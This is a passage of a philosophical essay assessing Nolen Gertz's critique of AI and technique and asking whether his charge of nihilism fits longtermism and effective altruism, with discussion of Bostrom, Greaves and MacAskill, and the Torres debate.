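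If AlphaProof had only produced something that looked like a proof, the checks would have failed. Gertz's remark about words strung together by statistical probability may still describe how a language model works, but it is no longer a reason to think the result is an imitation. The comparison to a brick wall also fits poorly, because although people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, the system found proofs that nobody had given it. A correct proof doesn't show whether the system understands mathematics or has experiences, so it remains an open question whether anyone is there to talk to.

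Other parts of Gertz's case don't depend on AI being a sham. A student who never learns to write because a program does it loses just as much if the program writes brilliantly, and is probably more tempted to use it. People who let a system decide how they should live also lose as much when its advice is good, and good advice is easier to follow without thinking. Gertz's complaint about alignment also becomes more pressing if systems get better at giving people whatever they ask for.

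Gertz's view that AI is unnecessary becomes harder to defend as AI becomes more capable. If a system could find a cure for a disease that researchers had failed to treat, patients would have a strong claim to it, and "efficiency" would poorly describe what they wanted. Gertz could reply that this justifies a tool for finding cures, not a general chatbot for students. That would be reasonable, but it would require judging uses of AI one by one, which is much closer to the AI ethics he criticizes.

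Gertz has another reply from Weizenbaum, who concluded that people shouldn't use AI even if it existed, because it would reach "even right answers" in the wrong way. This principle is hard to apply to mathematics, since a formal proof shows the steps to the answer and anyone can have a computer check them. It is more plausible for prison sentences. A defendant may reasonably want a judge who can understand what prison is like and take responsibility for the decision, even if a program would have chosen the same number of years.

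Ellul's prediction about work is less secure. He thought machines would keep people busy because machines need people to look after them. If AI systems learn to maintain themselves and other machines, that reason disappears. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) fears the opposite of what Ellul predicted. About once a week since ChatGPT's release, he has had fits of dread at the prospect that everyone will someday lose their job. Gertz can explain part of such a loss, because people who have learned to value themselves for the tasks they complete will have little left to value in themselves when machines do all those tasks. But they would also lose their income, and changing how they think about tasks would not replace it.

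Capable AI systems also create dangers that have little to do with how people see themselves. Gertz ranks the threat of AI below the "far more fundamental threat of technique". Technique may well be the deeper cause, if the pursuit of efficiency is what leads companies to build dangerous systems. But those systems could still be the more urgent problem and need to be dealt with first.

### Why companies build what their chiefs fear

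Gertz finds it predictable that companies pursue AI as a solution while worrying about the harm it may do. He thinks that in a society devoted to technique, people equate technological progress with human progress and assume that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Weizenbaum compared the supposed inevitability of AI with that of the atom bomb, and Gertz comments in his slides that "inevitability means no responsibility".

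At least one of these executives has since asked for regulation. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in The New York Times for a federal transparency standard that would require the leading AI developers to publish how they test their models for serious dangers and what they do to reduce those dangers.

The proposal shows that someone can run an AI company and still want the law to constrain it. It also suggests a simpler answer to Gertz's question. Company leaders who fear AI may keep building it because stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. If so, they don't have to value efficiency above everything else, and it makes sense for them to ask for rules that bind their competitors too. Gertz could respond that a transparency standard concerns how openly companies build AI and doesn't address why anyone should build it. He would be right, since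 a company could publish everything the standard required and go on building as before.

The Commonweal essay also draws on Ellul's argument that politicians can't restrain technology without endangering the security of the state, and can't judge it without advice from technicians. Gertz's example is the United States Congress, whose members hold hearings on the technology industry, show a poor grasp of the issues and end up depending on industry insiders and lobbyists. Ellul expected officials to follow a "rationalized system of decision-making" that nobody really controls. He did not call this technocracy, because he thought most technicians had no wish to rule. The proposal seems to fit Gertz's description, because lawmakers are depending on the industry when the head of an AI company drafts proposals for regulating AI companies, even if the proposals are good.

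Andrew Feenberg, another philosopher of technology, has charged Ellul with neglecting the fact that human decisions drive technological progress. Gertz answers that Ellul was pessimistic because he knew this. On Gertz's reading, Ellul never said that people cannot decide differently, and he challenged them to ask what deciding differently would take. Ellul saw three ways out of the world that technique has made. A nuclear war could destroy that world or at least its dependence on technology, God could intervene, or people could realize what they have created and start to build something better. Gertz says that Ellul kept writing because of the last possibility.

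That refutes the crude version of the charge, that Ellul makes freedom impossible, but it is less successful against a milder version. Gertz also reports Ellul's view that machines have become autonomous while humans have lost their autonomy, and anyone who takes this at all seriously needs to explain how people without autonomy could wake up. "Waking up" also describes a change of mind without saying who should do what next. Gertz's opening example is more helpful here. The screenwriters voted to strike over limits on AI, among other demands, without waiting for society to give up its faith in efficiency. Feenberg accuses Ellul of neglecting just this kind of human decision.

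## Does the charge of nihilism apply to longtermism and effective altruism?

Gertz has made no known public statement about longtermism, effective altruism or William MacAskill, and no effective altruist is known to have replied to him. He comes closest at the end of his 2018 book. Sullins reports that on pages 208 to 212 Gertz groups Nick Bostrom with Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Warwick, an engineer who had electronics implanted in his body. Sullins describes all three as techno-utopian and transhumanist thinkers. This description omits that Bostrom has also spent much of his career on how technology might destroy us.

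In another review of the book, also called *Nihilism and Technology*, Steven Umbrello (2020) writes that for Gertz the dangers of technology come from people's everyday nihilistic relations with it, not from existential risks. Umbrello belonged to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded, and he recommended the book highly.

Readers therefore have to infer from Gertz's published work how he might judge longtermism. That work contains material for two arguments, one about devaluing actual life and one about escaping responsibility, though Gertz might reject either.

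### An imagined life in place of an actual one

The first argument runs as follows:

1. A view is nihilistic if those who hold it devalue actual life for the sake of an imagined one.
2. Longtermists rank present needs by their effects on the far future.
3. So longtermism is nihilistic.

The first premise is close to Gertz's own words. A Full Stop review of his book *Nihilism* quotes him as saying that nihilism is "about believing in other worlds rather than accepting this one". In the excerpt *What Nihilism Is Not*, Gertz says that people lose sight of human goals when they believe in superhuman ones. He gave transhumanism as an example in *The Nihilist Smiled*, a 2020 interview with Wes del Val. He said that technology leads us to see life itself as a problem with a technological solution, so transhumanists look for meaning in "the dream of deathlessness" rather than in life.

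Some longtermist visions seem to fit this description. The critical essay *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* opens with one in which 10⁴⁵ digital people live happily in computer simulations spread across the Milky Way. According to the essay, anyone who finds this vision compelling and feasible must make protecting our ability to achieve it a key priority, and must care much less about how our actions affect people alive today.

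But the second premise is harder to connect with the first than it seems. Longtermists rank options, and a low-ranked option can still help people whose lives matter as much as anyone's. A dispatcher who sends the only ambulance to a crash with ten casualties instead of one with two hasn't decided that the two people's lives are worth less. Longtermists likewise say that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, which doesn't imply that people alive now don't matter.

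But if all lives have equal weight, a large enough number of future lives can outweigh all present ones. On a simple count of lives, raising the probability of those 10⁴⁵ lives by one part in 10³⁵ would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. The dispatcher's two casualties would get the ambulance on most other nights, but if the future is that large, present people might never take priority. A devout believer in heaven can likewise value earthly life and still always rank eternity above it. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* begins with Karl Popper's warning against letting dreams of a beautiful world draw us away from "the claims of men who suffer here and now". Popper added that no generation must be sacrificed for later ones. His position is very close to the reconstructed charge, though he reached it without drawing on Nietzsche.

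"Sacrifice" here, though, can mean either killing or robbing people for the sake of the future, or declining to help them because the money would do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish a claim about which options are best from a claim about what people ought to do, and they argue for the second on grounds meant to satisfy any plausible moral theory, including those on which consequences aren't all that matters. On their view, when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, provided that doing so doesn't seriously violate anyone's rights or demand too much of the person choosing. This doesn't permit atrocities, but it does let a donor pass over a child who will die of malaria, because on most views the child has no right to that particular donor's money. The first argument has real force here, though everyone who gives to one cause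 likewise passes over the people another would have saved.

### Is the future another world?

The argument also depends on treating the far future as an "imagined" life in the sense that worries Gertz. His main examples are heaven and Plato's invisible realm, which people appeal to because the visible world disappoints them. The year 3000 is different because it will happen in this world, and what people do now will affect it. It doesn't exist yet, but neither does next winter, and insulating a roof to prepare for winter isn't nihilistic.

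Gertz can't consistently object to every concern with what doesn't exist, because his Commonweal essay on Ellul ends with the hope that people will wake up and "start to create a new, better reality". He needs some way to distinguish that hope from an evasion. Given how much he says about hiding from despair, the most likely test is whether thinking about the future makes people pay closer attention to the present or avoid it.

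He came close to applying that test to a catastrophe when he spoke to del Val, about a month into the first coronavirus lockdowns. He said that many governments and citizens had responded nihilistically to early reports of the virus, treating it as people treat death, as something that for now happens only to others. He said they had also distracted themselves and left the worrying to medical professionals, just as people leave death to the military. Gertz compared those who had spent months raising the alarm to Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek legend whom nobody believed.

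By that standard, much longtermist work is the opposite of nihilistic. People who plan for pandemics or track asteroids pay attention to dangers that most of us would prefer not to think about. And unlike the Anthropocene antihumanists Kirsch describes, who welcome extinction, most longtermists care most about preventing it.

Nor do they have to look very far ahead to justify it, since a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, which were a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century and a billion dollars to prevent one in a hundred of such catastrophes, show roughly how much this matters. Suppose the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and ignore everyone who might have come after them. The billion dollars then saves an expected 80,000 lives:

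0.001 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000

That is $12,500 per life, about three times the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets. At a risk of 0.3 per cent the two would cost about the same per life, and above that AI safety would be cheaper. Someone who thinks the risk is a few per cent can therefore put AI safety first without giving any weight to the far future, while someone who accepts 0.1 per cent has to count future people to justify the same choice. The calculation is crude, since it counts every death equally and treats everyone who would die this century as alive today, but it shows that the dispute about AI spending is partly about the size of the risk, on which Gertz's concept of nihilism has no bearing.

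### Successors

The charge is more persuasive when the future belongs to beings unlike us. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, recalls that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and argued in a 2009 article, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", that many people would be better off if technology made them posthuman. UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present*, which treats Bostrom as the father of longtermism, says that when longtermists invoke humanity's "potential" they tend to draw on transhumanism, human expansion into space, and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of welfare). Greaves and MacAskill use "human" broadly enough to include digital descendants, so a future without any *Homo sapiens* could count as a success.

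Gertz's reviewers suggest what he would probably say about longtermism. According to Jon Greenaway's review on LSE Blogs, Gertz thinks transhumanists replace the dead God with a perfected techno-human, and he calls the result "Traditional Moral Values 2.0". Umbrello reads him the same way and adds that transhumanists keep the old morality behind a technological fix that looks radical. The accusation is that they change everything about human beings except the values that most need questioning. Similarly, a longtermist who adds up enormous numbers of happy digital lives keeps the existing idea of happiness. The calculation doesn't address Nietzsche's question of what our values are worth.

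Yet longtermists do question some inherited values. Most people feel that those close to them, in time as well as in family, come first, but longtermists have argued at length that distance in time is morally irrelevant. By Gertz's distinction between passive and active nihilists, the typical longtermist philosopher is therefore nearer to the active kind. These philosophers may have examined the wrong value or stopped too soon, but "passive" doesn't describe people who changed their careers because of an argument very well. It fits a follower who accepts the numbers without checking them better.

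Longtermism also doesn't require posthuman successors. A longtermist can want humanity to survive on this planet for another million years, in much its present form. The 10¹⁴ lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious case are of this kind. Gertz's complaint about the "posthuman" would not apply to that longtermist, and he could object only to the arithmetic.

### Effective altruists and the pleasures of pity

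Effective altruism is broader than longtermism, and many effective altruists give mainly to global health. Gertz's attack on pity is more relevant to them than anything he says about the posthuman. In the 2018 book, he applies that attack to crowdfunding. According to Sullins's summary of the chapter, people on platforms such as Kickstarter get the satisfaction of a rich patron by giving modest sums to the few they find worthy among the many who ask.

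Effective altruists would agree with a good deal of that. They think donors should stop choosing causes by how moving the appeal is. Someone who pays for bednets never learns which child would have died, so they have no particular person to feel superior to. Gertz also says that pity keeps lucky people from seeing the role of luck. But Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and Toby Ord helped to found in 2009, has an online calculator that shows donors in rich countries how high they rank in the world's income distribution, to persuade them that they can afford to give more.

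Gertz's point that pity leaves the underlying injustice alone is harder to answer. A bednet protects a child from mosquitoes but leaves the child's country as poor as before. Effective altruists usually reply that they would pay for political reform if it did more good, and some do. But the evidence for bednets comes from controlled trials, which nobody can run on a revolution or a trade treaty. Donors who want good evidence will tend to choose what researchers can measure, which is the same problem as with Ellul's "technique". UMBAU makes a related complaint about treating global health and AI alignment as matters of capital allocation.

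Longtermists have the opposite problem, because they rely on expert estimates to recommend work whose results nobody can measure. Critics should therefore not accuse longtermists of caring only about what they can count, or accuse effective altruists who buy bednets of gambling on speculation. The word "nihilism" makes it easy to accuse all of them of both.

Gleiberman, in a working paper from the University of Antwerp, denies that the movement divides in this way. Effective altruism is publicly defined as evidence-based giving against poverty, but Gleiberman argues that in practice it is a project to steer research and policy on new technologies, above all AI and biotechnology. Gleiberman traces its founders to an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around transhumanist thinkers, including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, and says the agenda also reflects the financial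 interests of major funders. If Gleiberman is right, Gertz's criticism of transhumanists would apply to effective altruism as a whole.

This account has some merit as a history of longtermism, but it is too narrow as a history of effective altruism as a whole. The founders of the charity evaluator GiveWell came from a hedge fund and wanted to know which charities worked, and Giving What We Can began by asking its members to pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Even a complete history would show only where people got their ideas, and someone who learned to worry about engineered viruses from a transhumanist may still be right to worry.

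### Who answers to people who don't exist?

The second reconstruction comes from Gertz's essay on posthumanism, where he argued that blaming all of humanity excuses the companies and governments most to blame. A similar excuse appears if "future people" replaces "humanity". People who don't exist can't vote, sue, strike or complain. An executive who claims to act on their behalf has taken on a duty that nobody can enforce, and can treat workers, neighbours or regulators as obstacles to a much larger cause. The conclusion is that duties to future people let the powerful avoid answering to people alive today.

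This describes a real temptation, but the conclusion is about the misuse of a duty, and people can misuse almost any duty. Kings claimed to answer to God, and directors who close a factory say they owe it to the shareholders. Whether concern for the future frees the powerful or restrains them depends mostly on who has the authority to enforce it. Since 2015, Wales has had a law that requires public bodies to consider the well-being of future generations, and a commissioner monitors them, so a minister there who ignores the future has more to explain.

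The career of Sam Bankman-Fried illustrates both sides. He was a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to longtermist causes, and his reputation for generosity made people more willing to trust him. His devotion to the future helped him look good, much as Gertz would expect. But in 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers, and that devotion did not excuse the harm he had done to existing people.

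Gertz also has reason not to dismiss duties to future people. The central example in his Commonweal essay on posthumanism is climate change, and much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born. The companies he blames are, among other things, wronging those people. If a chief executive said that they didn't count because they don't exist, Gertz would surely call that an evasion too. So he would have to agree with longtermists that we owe future people something. His disagreement would have to be about how far ahead the duty reaches, and whether it includes bringing vast numbers of people into existence as well as leaving a habitable planet to those who will exist anyway.

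That last distinction matters because most of the value in longtermist calculations comes from people who will live only if things go well, and many philosophers doubt that we wrong anyone by failing to create them. Someone who shares that doubt can still worry about the climate in 2200 and want to prevent human extinction for the sake of the people it would kill. That person would accept nearly everything in Gertz's essay and a fair part of what longtermists recommend.

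### What longtermists have told another critic

The closest thing to a longtermist reply to these arguments is the response to Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Torres published two essays against longtermism in 2021, with Bostrom's writings as a main target. The replies to Torres apply to Gertz only where the two critics' arguments overlap.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, accused Torres of misrepresenting longtermists' beliefs by quoting selectively. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit "gets almost everything wrong" about both the criticisms and longtermism, and reprinted Balwit's entire text with comments between the passages. Torres also pointed out that Bostrom, whose views Balwit was defending, ran the institute where Balwit worked.

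Balwit's employer gives readers a reason to check the argument, but not to reject it. Reprinting the text in full was better, because nobody could then say that Torres had quoted Balwit out of context. But Balwit's complaint was about Torres's treatment of longtermist writers, and quoting Balwit fairly doesn't show that Torres had quoted those writers fairly.

A famous passage in Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk shows why the question is difficult. He writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than certainly saving a billion lives. Quoted alone, this sounds like contempt for the billion, but in the paper it is a step in a calculation, and Bostrom introduces it as something one *might* argue. The context doesn't remove the implication, because if the calculation is right, the tiny reduction in risk still takes priority over saving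 a billion people. A critic who calls Bostrom callous needs to quote him very carefully, while the charge that his reasoning can override any present claim depends only on the reasoning. The first reconstructed argument makes this second charge.

Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, was more conciliatory than Balwit. He granted that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom hold, but said that they miss newer formulations of longtermism. Bostrom argued in 2003 from total utilitarianism, whereas Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case survives if people are averse to risk, give priority to the worse off, or hold other views about the value of adding people to the world. This helps against critics of total utilitarianism but much less against the reconstructed charge, because the newer versions still make effects on the far future decisive, which a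 follower of Gertz would dislike. The more cautious case does at least protect rights, which rules out the worst things that Popper feared.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A Harmful Idea* thought that both sides had made the mistake of treating human values as simple. The commenter wrote that nobody should expect to derive a theory of population from a few simple premises, and that many of the common-sense problems with longtermism arise only if people's preferences have to be simple. On this view, a person can care about the distant future without letting it settle every question, much as people love their children without giving them everything they own.

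Some critics say that longtermism would be false even if we had promising ways to benefit enormous numbers of future people. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, proves that anyone who rejects it this firmly must also give up other principles that are very hard to give up. He thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts. The reconstructed charge of nihilism is the sort of objection he has in mind, since it is meant to hold however good our chances of helping the future are.

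Gertz has an objection of the kind Wilkinson recommends, though he aimed it at transhumanists. He doubts that we can predict future technology from past progress, or that a mind could run on a computer. If he is right on both counts, we can leave the 10⁴⁵ digital people out of the calculation without relying on a theory of nihilism.
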